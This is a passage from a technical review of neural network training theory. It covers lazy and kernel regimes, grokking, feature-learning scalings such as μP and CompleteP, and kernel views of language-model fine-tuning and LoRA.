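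| Model | Exponent, dogs and horses | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much | 0.28 |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much | 0.22 |
| Finite network's initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 times as much | 0.19 |

The third column is calculated from the exponents for dogs and horses, without the error floor that Vyas and colleagues allowed for in their fits.

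A difference of a few points of accuracy at one training-set size may come from tuning, and the order can reverse at another size. On the dogs and horses, the infinite-width kernel was ahead of the network on the smallest training sets. If a kernel and a network have the same exponent, the kernel needs a fixed multiple of the network's data to match it. If the kernel's exponent is lower, that multiple grows with the size of the training set. Suppose both have an error of 10 per cent with 1,000 examples. With a million examples, the exponents in the table would give an error of 1.2 per cent for the network and 2.3 per cent for the infinite-width kernel. The kernel would need about 21 million examples to match the network. This gap is milder than the one in the sample-complexity theorems, but it occurs on realistic images.

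The network kept its advantage when its width and training procedure changed. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024, and it stayed above 0.29 without momentum, without early stopping or with the whole training set in each batch. At a fixed training-set size, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Vyas and colleagues note that the equivalence between network and kernel applies when the width far exceeds the number of examples, but practical networks are almost always much narrower.

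The learning rate mattered more. Tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, while dividing it by 10 lowered the exponent to 0.262 and dividing it by 1,000 lowered it to 0.204, slightly below the infinite-width kernel's. This is a serious qualification because most of the proofs concern gradient flow or very small steps. On a small artificial task, where they could reduce the learning rate until the results stopped changing, the network still did better than both kernels. Large steps therefore seem to account for much of the network's advantage on images, though a network can outperform its kernel without them.

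*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. It studies gradient descent with steps so large that the curvature of the loss stays near the highest value at which training is stable. When the curvature fell, the kernel's alignment with the labels often rose quickly.

Vyas and colleagues also disputed the idea that the kernel's improvement slows after a short early phase. They extracted the kernel at many points while training a network on 64,000 images, and fitted each one to the whole training set. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved much like its initial kernel. After that, the kernel's error followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes until the network's training error fell below 5 per cent, at epoch 32. On ordinary axes, such a line looks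 like a steep drop followed by a plateau. If the error halves between epochs 1 and 4, for instance, it takes until epoch 16 to halve again.

This reconciles the two groups' results on accuracy. The slowdown that Fort and colleagues found still stands, because it is in the kernel distance, which is a different quantity from accuracy. But *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) describes a residual network on CIFAR-5m whose kernel kept aligning with the task throughout training, and whose loss fell faster than one would predict from its final kernel.

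### Runs that start out lazy

A lazy phase can last much longer than half an epoch. In grokking, a network fits its training set early but does badly on new inputs until much later, when its test error finally falls. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay as late feature learning. Their simplest example has the target ½(β·x)² and the network

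f(w, x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + εh²/2

The output weights are fixed. In D dimensions, the initial kernel has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions but only 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. It is therefore badly aligned with the target and needs on the order of D² examples, as it would for any quadratic, while a network that learns features can need only a number proportional to D. With a training set between these two sizes, the network can first fit the training data using its initial features while predicting new inputs poorly, and generalize only after its weights have turned towards β.

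Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. In the limit of infinite α, the network never generalizes well. Kumar and colleagues used no weight decay, and the norm of the weights grew during training, which rules out shrinking weights as a general explanation of grokking.

Chizat and colleagues define laziness only over training until the algorithm stops, so a run that would eventually grok may count as lazy if it is stopped early. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally describes two phases. Training first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the feature-learning one, and weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a case of poor initialization, because making the initial weights smaller relative to the target removes the delay in generalization.

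The explanation is less secure for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Kumar and colleagues reported that α also controlled grokking in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found a flaw in this use of α. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α², which keeps the steps comparable for stochastic gradient descent with the square loss. Singh and colleagues used cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so α largely cancels, and dividing the learning rate by α² just makes the steps smaller. At α = 10, the steps and the weight decay per step are both about a hundred times smaller.

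With a fixed learning rate, larger values of α instead made the transformer generalize sooner. Its features also changed continuously, even on the training examples, which is hard to reconcile with a lazy first phase. Singh and colleagues tested only modular addition with adaptive optimizers, so their result doesn't refute the explanation for Kumar and colleagues' polynomial example.

Noise in the labels can also end a lazy phase. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, added a fresh error of +σ or −σ to the label at every step. Du, Zhai and colleagues' convergence proof relies on exponentially shrinking gradients, but with fresh noise the gradients never die away. Each step changes the squared length of a first-layer weight vector wᵢ by roughly

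−η² (error)² (x·wᵢ)²

as long as its output weight is small. The first layer therefore shrinks little by little, until the network is in much the same position as one that started with small weights. It can then align with the target. Gradient flow would miss this effect, because terms of order η² vanish in the limit of small steps.

Zhang and colleagues define the lazy regime as each neuron moving at most 1/√m from its initial value, and prove that every neuron leaves it. That threshold is low, since ordinary lazy training also moves neurons by a distance of this order. Their experiment on 64 CIFAR-10 images is more persuasive. A wide residual network closely followed its linearization when trained without label noise, but with noise it took a clearly different path and its first-layer weights shrank. Label noise also raised ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 points, though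 this alone doesn't show that leaving the lazy regime caused the gain.

### A direct test at width 10,000

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested whether wide networks make the same predictions as their kernels. They generated 1,000 data points with 15 input dimensions from a random function whose covariance was the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. They then trained ReLU networks of width 10,000 on two thirds of the points for thousands of epochs at a small learning rate, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

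The networks' average test error (root mean square) was 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, a 7 per cent reduction. The matching kernels' error was about 0.063 with either depth. Gaussian-process kernels did almost as well as the tangent kernels.

Liu, Tai and colleagues conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice. But the kernels had an unusual advantage because the data came from one of them. The networks' larger errors also don't necessarily mean that their kernels changed during training, since slow progress along directions with small eigenvalues could have left the training unfinished. In addition, the theorem of Arora and colleagues requires an initial output close to zero, which Liu, Tai and colleagues don't list among its assumptions. The experiment shows that a width of 10,000 doesn't guarantee kernel-like predictions, but it doesn't identify the cause.

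### What a kernel measured after training explains

The kernel at the end of training, or after kernel, usually describes the trained network well. Vyas and colleagues took this kernel from networks trained on n images, discarded the networks' predictions, and fitted the kernel from scratch to the same n images. Its accuracy was very close to the network's at every n they tried. Fitting from scratch avoids the problem with models linearized partway through training, and the result agrees with Geiger and colleagues' earlier one. In *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021), a support vector machine using the kernel was much more accurate than the network for a good part of training.

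No single kernel taken after training explains how the network improves with data, though. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images, froze them, and fitted them to training sets of different sizes. The exponents, which measure how fast performance improves with data, were 0.103 and 0.097, lower than the initial kernel's 0.185. The frozen kernels need few examples to do well because they already contain what the network learned from thousands of labels, so a lower exponent doesn't make them worse than the initial kernel. But further data helped them much less than it helped the network. When the final fit always used 500 images, the kernel kept improving as the network that supplied it trained on more images, up to about a million.

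The after kernel therefore explains the network's predictions only once training has produced it. Standard generalization bounds don't cover it, because they assume a kernel chosen without looking at the labels. For any labels y of +1 and −1, even coin flips, a kernel matrix **K** equal to yyᵀ plus a tiny multiple of the identity is almost perfectly aligned with the labels, and y·**K**⁻¹y is about 1. With 50,000 examples, the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound would then bound the test loss at about 0.006 for labels that nobody can predict. A theory based on the after kernel would have to explain why gradient descent finds a kernel that also works on new inputs.

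## 2020 to 2026: very wide networks that still learn features

Width alone does not make a network lazy. Kernel theory relies on an infinite-width limit in which the features stay fixed during training, but in another infinite-width limit they keep changing. Theorists were already studying this second limit before Chizat and Bach wrote their note on lazy training. The guarantees for this limit are weaker than those for the kernel limit.

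### A global convergence theorem for two-layer networks

Seven months before that note, Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, had proved that gradient flow can find a global minimum without being lazy. Their two-layer network averages its neurons, which is the mean-field scaling of 1/m:

f(x) = (1/m) (Φ(u₁, x) + … + Φ(uₘ, x))

The vector uᵢ holds all the weights of neuron i. When m is infinite, a probability distribution over the possible values of u describes the whole network, and the output is the average of Φ under that distribution. Since the output is linear in the distribution, a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. But gradient flow only moves existing neurons, so it can stall at a distribution where adding a neuron with different weights would lower the loss.

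The theorem assumes that:

- the network is infinitely wide
- the loss is a smooth, convex function of the outputs
- Φ is differentiable and 2-homogeneous in u, so doubling a neuron's weights quadruples its output
- the initial neurons point in every direction, for instance because their weights are spread over a sphere
- the distribution of neurons converges as training continues

The theorem also assumes a technical regularity condition, which Chizat and Bach don't expect to matter in practice. Under these assumptions, the distribution converges to a global minimum of the loss. For finite networks, the loss approaches the same minimum as width and training time both go to infinity, regardless of which grows faster. A second version of the theorem covers sigmoid neurons, whose output is bounded.

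To see why the initial directions matter, let g(u) be the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small amount of neuron u to the network. At a global minimum g is never negative, because no extra neuron would help. Suppose that g is negative in some direction. Each neuron follows du/dt = −∇g(u), and 2-homogeneity gives u·∇g(u) = 2g(u), so

d‖u‖²/dt = −4g(u) = −4g(u/‖u‖) · ‖u‖²

Neurons that point in that direction therefore grow exponentially, and training moves away from the bad distribution. The argument fails if no neuron points that way. A finite set of neurons always leaves gaps, so only an infinitely wide network can satisfy the assumption exactly.

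The theorem does not give a convergence rate or a width that would be enough in practice. Chizat and Bach called their subject "an ideal dynamics that one can only hope to approximate", and they could not prove that the distribution converges. The theorem also does not cover the ordinary ReLU network, because the kink in ReLU leaves the gradient flow undefined. Chizat and Bach proved the result for a version that replaces each weight with its signed square.

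The theorem covers more than the kernel proofs in that it can apply to the expected loss over every input the source might produce, not just the training loss. But using the expected loss amounts to assuming unlimited data, and the theorem doesn't establish how many examples would be enough.

Chizat and Bach used narrow networks in their experiments. When a teacher with four ReLU neurons generated the labels, a student with five neurons failed to match it, but students with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded. They also compared this method with fixing neurons on a grid and training only their output weights. The number of neurons the grid needs grows exponentially with the dimension, while on several synthetic problems the method with moving neurons needed only slightly more neurons than the teacher had.

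Three other groups derived the same limit for the square loss in 2018, mostly to measure how closely stochastic gradient descent follows it. One of them, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, obtained a quantitative result, but for a version of the algorithm with added noise, which reaches only an approximate minimum.

### Deep networks have two kinds of limit

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach had called the usual random initialization practically unavoidable for very large networks with more than two layers, which seemed to make lazy training unavoidable too. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, avoided lazy training by keeping the usual initial weights in the hidden layers, making the output weights smaller, and giving each layer its own learning rate.

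They considered every scaling in which each layer's initial weights and learning rate vary as powers of the width m. They excluded scalings that make activations or outputs blow up or that leave the network's function unchanged during training. They proved that each remaining scaling has exactly one of two limits. Either the activations in the last hidden layer change by an amount that does not vanish as the network widens, or the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

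During training, the activations in the last hidden layer of a network of width m change by an amount of order m^(−r). If r is zero the network learns features, and if r is positive it becomes lazy as m grows. The usual tangent-kernel scaling has r = ½. A network with r = 0.1 also becomes lazy, but at m = 10,000 its activations still change by about 0.4, so the infinite-width limit describes it poorly.

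The classification assumes a tanh or slightly smoothed ReLU non-linearity and a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows. It fails without the non-linearity, because a two-layer linear network that trains only its first layer can change its features and still follow a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu also proved that if a network has a feature-learning limit, its initial output must be zero in that limit, so it is centred without any subtraction or doubling trick.

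Standard practice for a network of width m, with initial weights of order 1/√m and a single learning rate, leads to a kernel limit. If the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/m, the outputs diverge as the width grows, and at 1/m the features stay fixed in the limit. In tests on CIFAR-10 with two hidden layers, the highest usable learning rate fell like 1/m. Yang and Hu stress that the result concerns the limit and that finite networks with this scaling do learn features, so it does not show that the standard networks people use are lazy.

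### The μP rules

Yang and Hu called their proposal the maximal update parameterization (μP). It is the only scaling in their class that lets every layer's weights change as much as possible while the network remains stable. The table shows how the learning rate and the typical size of the initial weights depend on m. The last column, for Adam, follows Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Don't be lazy*.

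| Layer | Initial weights, kernel scaling | Initial weights, μP | Learning rate, kernel scaling | Learning rate, μP | Learning rate, μP with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | m | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1/m | 1 | 1/m |
| Output | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |

Under gradient descent, μP starts the output weights √m times smaller than the kernel scaling does and makes the learning rates of all earlier layers m times larger. The smaller output weights reduce the gradients in those layers by a factor of √m, but with the larger learning rates, the weights there still change √m times more. In a two-layer network, this is equivalent to scaling the output by 1/m instead of 1/√m.

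A single step of gradient descent shows the difference in a two-layer network with input x = 1, an error of 1 and a base learning rate of 1, if we ignore the slope of the non-linearity. The signal entering each neuron starts at about 1 and changes by the neuron's output weight times the learning rate of the first layer. This changes the output by that amount times the output weight, summed over all m neurons.

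| Scaling | Width m | Output weight | First-layer learning rate | Change in each neuron | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kernel | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| μP | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| μP | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The output changes by the same amount in all four cases. In the wide lazy network, this change comes from ten thousand neurons each changing by about 1 per cent. Under μP, each neuron changes by about its initial size, however many neurons there are.

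The first layer needs its own scaling rule. If one only shrinks the output weights and raises the overall learning rate, the hidden layers learn features, but the first layer's activations change by just 1/m of their initial size, where m is the number of neurons per layer. With 10,000 neurons per layer, that is 0.01 per cent, so the first layer is effectively frozen.

Yang and Hu tested the kernel and feature-learning limits on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word so that similar words get similar lists. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, the cities separated from the states. The infinitely wide feature-learning network also did better on word analogies than the kernel and finite networks, though the finite networks approached its accuracy as they became wider. The results were similar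 for recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. Both experiments used a shortcut for linear networks with one hidden layer, because the feature-learning limit is otherwise hard to compute.

The rules extend beyond the plain networks of 2020. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) derives both kinds of limit for adaptive optimizers such as Adam. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that μP is the only stable scaling under which the weight matrices and their updates satisfy a certain condition throughout training. That result covers convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers.

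### Do networks of different widths learn the same things?

If wide networks are close to a common limit, a learning rate that suits a narrow network should also suit a wide one. In a 2022 experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, Yang, Hu and others trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the networks became wider, but under μP it stayed almost the same. Developers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one, which makes μP one of the few products of infinite-width theory with a direct practical use.

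This hyperparameter transfer works better than the theory can explain. The theorems describe infinite width, and Simon and colleagues point out that practical networks are much narrower than the number of examples they train on. Transfer is useful only if the best settings stop changing at modest widths, and the theorems don't establish the width at which this happens. Later work suggests that a few statistics of the weight matrices converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

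Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained μP networks of many widths, mostly on fresh data at every step, and looked for the width beyond which the loss curves nearly coincided.

| Task | Network | Width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m images | residual | 128 | one pass through 5 million images |
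| ImageNet | residual | about 512 | four passes |
| Wikitext-103 | transformer | about 4,000 | one pass |

People use all of these widths in practice, and GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. The wide networks were similar in more than their loss. They gave nearly the same scores to individual test images and words, and they had similar feature kernels and attention patterns. In the residual networks, the signals entering the neurons followed a bell curve at the start of training. By the end, their distribution had changed to a different shape, which was almost the same at every large width. A kernel limit can't account for this shared change. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency with the tangent-kernel scaling.

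They could not compute the infinite-width limit for these networks, so they used the widest network they had trained instead. The widths in the table also depend on how long training lasts, since a longer run would need a wider network to stay close to the limit. On ImageNet and on text, narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind, and wider networks kept up for longer.

Part of the difference comes from random initial weights, and averaging the predictions of several networks removes that part. But on the harder tasks, an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. In Geiger and colleagues' smaller experiments, averaging had removed almost all the effect of width, so their result doesn't seem to carry over to ImageNet or language. When the networks trained many times on the same 200,000 images, their training loss did not settle to a common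 value even at the largest widths, although their test performance did.

### Layers that become lazy with depth

μP controls the effect of width, but large language models also have many layers. Transformers add a correction at each layer, as residual networks do, so their designers face the same choice of how much to shrink these corrections as the number of layers L grows:

h → h + L^(−p) F(h)

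Here h is the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and F is the layer's computation. The two main candidates for p are ½ and 1. Both keep the signals stable, but Dey and colleagues argue that only p = 1 keeps every layer non-linear in its own weights.

Their example is a layer that computes F(h) = uvh, with two weights u and v. It contains the same product as the model uv − 1. For the output to change by a fixed amount in total, each layer must contribute about 1/L, which requires the weights to change by about L^(p−1). The part of the layer's contribution that is linear in these changes has size

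L^(−p) · L^(p−1) = 1/L

and the part that contains the product of the two changes has size

L^(−p) · L^(2(p−1)) = L^(p−2)

The ratio of the second part to the first is L^(p−1), which is 1 at any depth when p = 1 and 1/√L when p = ½. With p = ½, the ratio falls from 0.5 at 4 layers to 0.1 at 100, so each layer gets closer to its linearization as the network deepens. This milder form of laziness, called "lazy-ODE", still allows the features to change.

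Dey and colleagues call the scaling with p = 1 CompleteP. It was the only scaling they compared whose best learning rate and initial weights stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers. They used settings from a two-layer model to train language models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The percentages in the table compare the computation each scaling needs with that of ordinary μP, which doesn't shrink the corrections.

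| Model | μP, loss | p = ½, loss | CompleteP, loss | Compute saved, p = ½ | Compute saved, CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers (best shape) | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | −23.7% | 34.4% |

On a set of reading and common-sense tests, the 179-layer models averaged 52.0 per cent with μP, 50.1 with p = ½ and 54.3 with CompleteP. CompleteP also made deep, narrow models more competitive. With CompleteP, a model only 12 times as wide as it was deep stayed within 1 per cent of the best loss, while μP needed a ratio of about 39.

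Dey and colleagues attribute the savings of 12 and 34 per cent over μP to mismatched settings rather than to laziness. Under μP, settings tuned on a shallow model no longer suit a deep one, and the mismatch gets worse with each added layer. The comparison between p = ½ and p = 1 bears more directly on laziness, but its settings also came from a two-layer model, and the best settings for p = ½ shift with depth. The p = ½ model's deficit may therefore reflect mismatched settings as well as laziness itself. Dey and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, that laziness causes the shift, since the best settings for a shallow network depend partly on non-linear effects that fade as the network deepens. Retuning the p = ½ model at 179 layers would help separate the two explanations by showing how much of the deficit remained.

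### Depth as a substitute for width

Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, went back to the mean-field approach and proved that a very deep residual network can behave like an infinitely wide one even if its layers are narrow. Each of the L layers has M hidden units, and the network multiplies every unit's contribution by α/(LM). If α stays fixed, then after a given number of gradient steps the network's output differs from that of its infinite limit by at most order

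1/L + 1/√(LM)

The first term comes from approximating a smooth change over depth with L separate jumps. The second is sampling error. The units start with independent random weights and each layer changes the signal only slightly, so the signal in effect averages over all LM units. Chizat compares this to stochastic gradient descent, where many small steps average out the noise in individual batches. The number of layers corresponds to the number of steps, and M to the batch size.

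He checked the formula on a small problem with ten training examples, and the measured error closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). By this fit, a network with 100 layers and one hidden unit per layer is about 0.024 from the limit. The distance falls to about 0.004 with 100 units per layer.

The lazy-ODE regime arises when α grows with network size but stays well below √(LM). The weights then move by only order 1/α. Dey and colleagues' p = ½ corresponds to the upper end of this range, where the layers still become linear but the randomness of the initial weights no longer averages out.

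The constants in these bounds depend on D, the length of the list of numbers passed between layers, which is in the thousands for a large language model. For layers that are themselves small two-layer networks, Chizat proved a bound of 1/L + √(D/(LM)), with a suitable scaling and a cap on the size of the gradients. The bound requires M to be at least proportional to D. In practice M and D are usually similar, so the second term is about 1/√L and increasing them together doesn't reduce it. At 100 layers, this term is 0.1 times an unknown constant. A companion paper, *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026), lets D grow too and bounds the remaining error by order 1/√D.

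### Rates or features

The kernel theory and the feature-learning theory each lack something the other provides. Here n is the number of training examples and, as before, λ₀ is the smallest kernel eigenvalue and δ is the failure probability.

| Result | Features | What it establishes | Size of network | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Zhai and colleagues | almost frozen | zero training loss, exponentially fast | width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | unlimited |
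| Chizat and Bach | change | global minimum, if the neurons settle | infinite width | unlimited, no rate |
| Yang and Hu | change | training approaches a definite limit | infinite width | fixed number of steps |
| Chizat | change | distance from the limit | finite width and depth | fixed number of steps |

The last two results establish that large networks train alike, but they don't guarantee a low loss, because training in the shared limit could in principle get stuck at a high loss. Chizat's bound measures how fast a network approaches that limit as it grows, whereas the rate in the kernel proofs measures how fast the loss falls during training.

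The kernel proofs rely on a nearly constant kernel for their exponential rate. Once the features change, we need another reason for the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay bounded away from zero. Some theorems combine feature learning with explicit numbers, such as the sample counts of Damian and colleagues, but only for special targets and layer-by-layer training.

Simon and colleagues favored feature learning in their April 2026 survey, concluding that the kernel limit, in which hidden representations do not change, "is not the right one to study". Arthur Jacot, who helped introduce the tangent kernel, is a co-author. The survey leaves open whether 1/L or 1/√L gives the more important depth limit.

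According to the survey, many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere on a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that no one has made it precise or proved it. Vyas and colleagues found agreement between networks of different widths, which supports the hypothesis for short runs on fresh data. The hypothesis would be false if being finite brought some general benefit that a larger network could not get otherwise.

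## 2022 to 2026: fine-tuning of pretrained models as a lazy process

The kernel account has worked best for fine-tuning, which takes a network already trained on a large general dataset and trains it a little further on a smaller, specific one. This is the standard way to adapt a language model to a particular task.

The laziness criterion κ suggests one reason fine-tuning may be lazy: κ is proportional to the model's initial error, which pretraining can make small. In the two-parameter model uv − 1, lowering the target from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying the output by α = 10. Either change makes the tangent kernel rise by 10 per cent instead of 100.

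A second reason is that the features are better. One can compute a tangent kernel at any weights, and at pretrained weights its features, which are the network's gradients, reflect what the network has learned. In an earlier test on several image-recognition tasks, Wei and colleagues found that regression with such a kernel came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning.

Good features can make a kernel method accurate even if the network itself moves far from its linearization. Testing whether fine-tuning is lazy therefore requires measuring how far the network moves during training, as well as measuring accuracy.

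### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured both. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks. They used only 16 or 64 examples per class and repeated each experiment with five random samples.

Most runs used a prompt, which turns classification into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, one can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The usual alternative is to attach a new classifier to the network.

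A run counted as kernel-like if it passed three tests. Kernel regression had to reach at least 90 per cent of fine-tuning's score. The linearized network, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2.

Kernel regression consistently passed the first test on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those were kernel-like. The table gives test accuracy on some of the tasks for ordinary stochastic gradient descent and for its kernel.

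| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class (%) | Kernel, 16 per class (%) | Fine-tuned, 64 per class (%) | Kernel, 64 per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| AG News (topic) | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| QNLI (entailment) | 62.1 | 60.1 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
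| TREC (question type) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues set their thresholds by hand, and the thresholds are loose. The model uv − 1 with a target of 1 is far from lazy but would meet similar ones. Its kernel doubles, which is a relative change of only 1, and its linearization, evaluated at the final weights, gives 83 per cent of the required change in output. "Kernel-like" here means that the linearization captures much of what fine-tuning does, which is weaker than the closeness between model and linearization in the theorems of Chizat and colleagues.

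The samples were also very small, and success with 64 examples per class is weak evidence about fine-tuning on tens of thousands. On five of the six sentence-pair tasks, the kernel fell further behind fine-tuning when the number of examples per class rose from 16 to 64. On SNLI, the gap grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points. The scores vary by a few points between samples, and on TREC the gap narrowed, so this is only a hint. But it agrees with Vyas and colleagues' finding that networks trained from scratch improved faster with more data than their initial kernels did.

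### Why prompts mattered

On tasks where kernel regression trailed fine-tuning by only about 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 points without one. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about very wide pretrained models. They call a task natural if, before fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output tends to zero on every example as the width grows. For the square loss, this derivative is the error, so a natural task is one that an infinitely wide pretrained model already solves, given the right prompt. Under some further conditions, they prove that fine-tuning on a natural task is lazy.

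The theorem assumes much of its conclusion, since a model with almost nothing left to learn hardly needs to change its parameters. But it does predict that fine-tuning should stop being lazy when the prompt doesn't suit the task. Fine-tuning was consistently not kernel-like on five tasks, and Malladi and colleagues found a problem with the prompt for each. The TREC prompt was only a colon. The MNLI and SNLI prompts joined two sentences with the word "Maybe", which was often ungrammatical. The QNLI prompt put a yes-or-no word after questions that couldn't be answered yes or no, and the MPQA task attached a full-sentence prompt to phrases of one or two words.

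The entailment tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, don't fit this explanation well. The kernel did badly on MNLI and SNLI, where the pretrained model was much better than chance before fine-tuning, but fairly well on QNLI and RTE, where the model started close to chance. If a good start were the whole explanation, these results should have been reversed. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for this.

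AG News is a different kind of exception, because the kernel solved it but fine-tuning with Adam was not kernel-like. Malladi and colleagues suspect the learning rate was the cause. A very small one would probably have been enough to solve the task, but they chose the one that gave the best accuracy, and larger steps lead to more complex training.

Adam also needs its own kernel. Early in training it behaves roughly like a method that moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues derived the matching kernel,

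K(x, x') = ∇f(w₀, x) · sign(∇f(w₀, x'))

which no longer treats the two inputs symmetrically. They mention another paper showing that no kernel can describe Adam in general once training has gone on for longer and the batches are large.

### Low-rank adaptation

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix in RoBERTa-base, a rank of 8 reduces the number of trainable parameters from 589,824 to 12,288.

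One of the thin matrices starts with random values and the other with zeros, so BA starts at zero. The gradient for the random matrix also starts at zero, because it has the zero matrix as a factor. The gradient for the zero matrix is a random projection of the full gradient for W. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, and the entries of a tangent kernel are inner products of gradients. Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA with a large enough rank has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning. They point out that this explains LoRA's success only on tasks where full fine-tuning is itself lazy.

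LoRA also complicates the optimization. The loss of a linearized model is convex in the change to W, but LoRA writes that change as a product of two matrices, A and B, like uv in the toy model, and the loss is not convex in A and B. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) proves that every local minimum is still a global one if the rank is large enough. The theorem assumes the kernel regime, so it can't establish that a particular fine-tuning run is in that regime.

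Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard applied the tangent kernel to another use of fine-tuned weights in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). A task vector τ is the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning on one task. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained weights can produce one model that handles several tasks. In a linearized model, the effects of two task vectors on the output add up exactly:

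f̄(w₀ + τ₁ + τ₂, x) = f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·τ₁ + ∇f(w₀, x)·τ₂

Linearity still doesn't guarantee that the combined model works, though it makes the requirement simpler to state. On an input from the first task, the term with τ₂ has to be close to zero, or the second task interferes with the first. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this requirement weight disentanglement.

### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

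Instead of hoping that fine-tuning stays near the pretrained weights w₀, one can force it to. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss. With the squared error ‖f − y‖² on the training set as the loss R, gradient flow becomes

dw/dt = −∇R(w) − λ(w − w₀)

Let E be the initial error ‖f(w₀, X) − y‖, and let G be the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can change the outputs. The penalized loss never rises, and the penalty starts at zero, so the error never exceeds E. The gradient of R is then at most 2GE. It can push the weights away from w₀ at no more than this speed, while the penalty pulls them back at λ times their distance. Together these give

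‖w(t) − w₀‖ ≤ 2GE · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

The distance can't exceed 2GE/λ, however long training lasts. As λ goes to zero, the bound becomes 2GEt, which grows without limit as training continues. For λ = 1 and t = 100, the time-dependent part is 1 with the penalty and 100 without it. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compare the unpenalized case to Theorem 2.3 of Chizat and colleagues with α = 1, so the penalty serves the same purpose as a large scale factor.

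The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind Chizat and colleagues' Theorem 2.2 bounds the unpenalized distance by E√t, which grows much more slowly than t.

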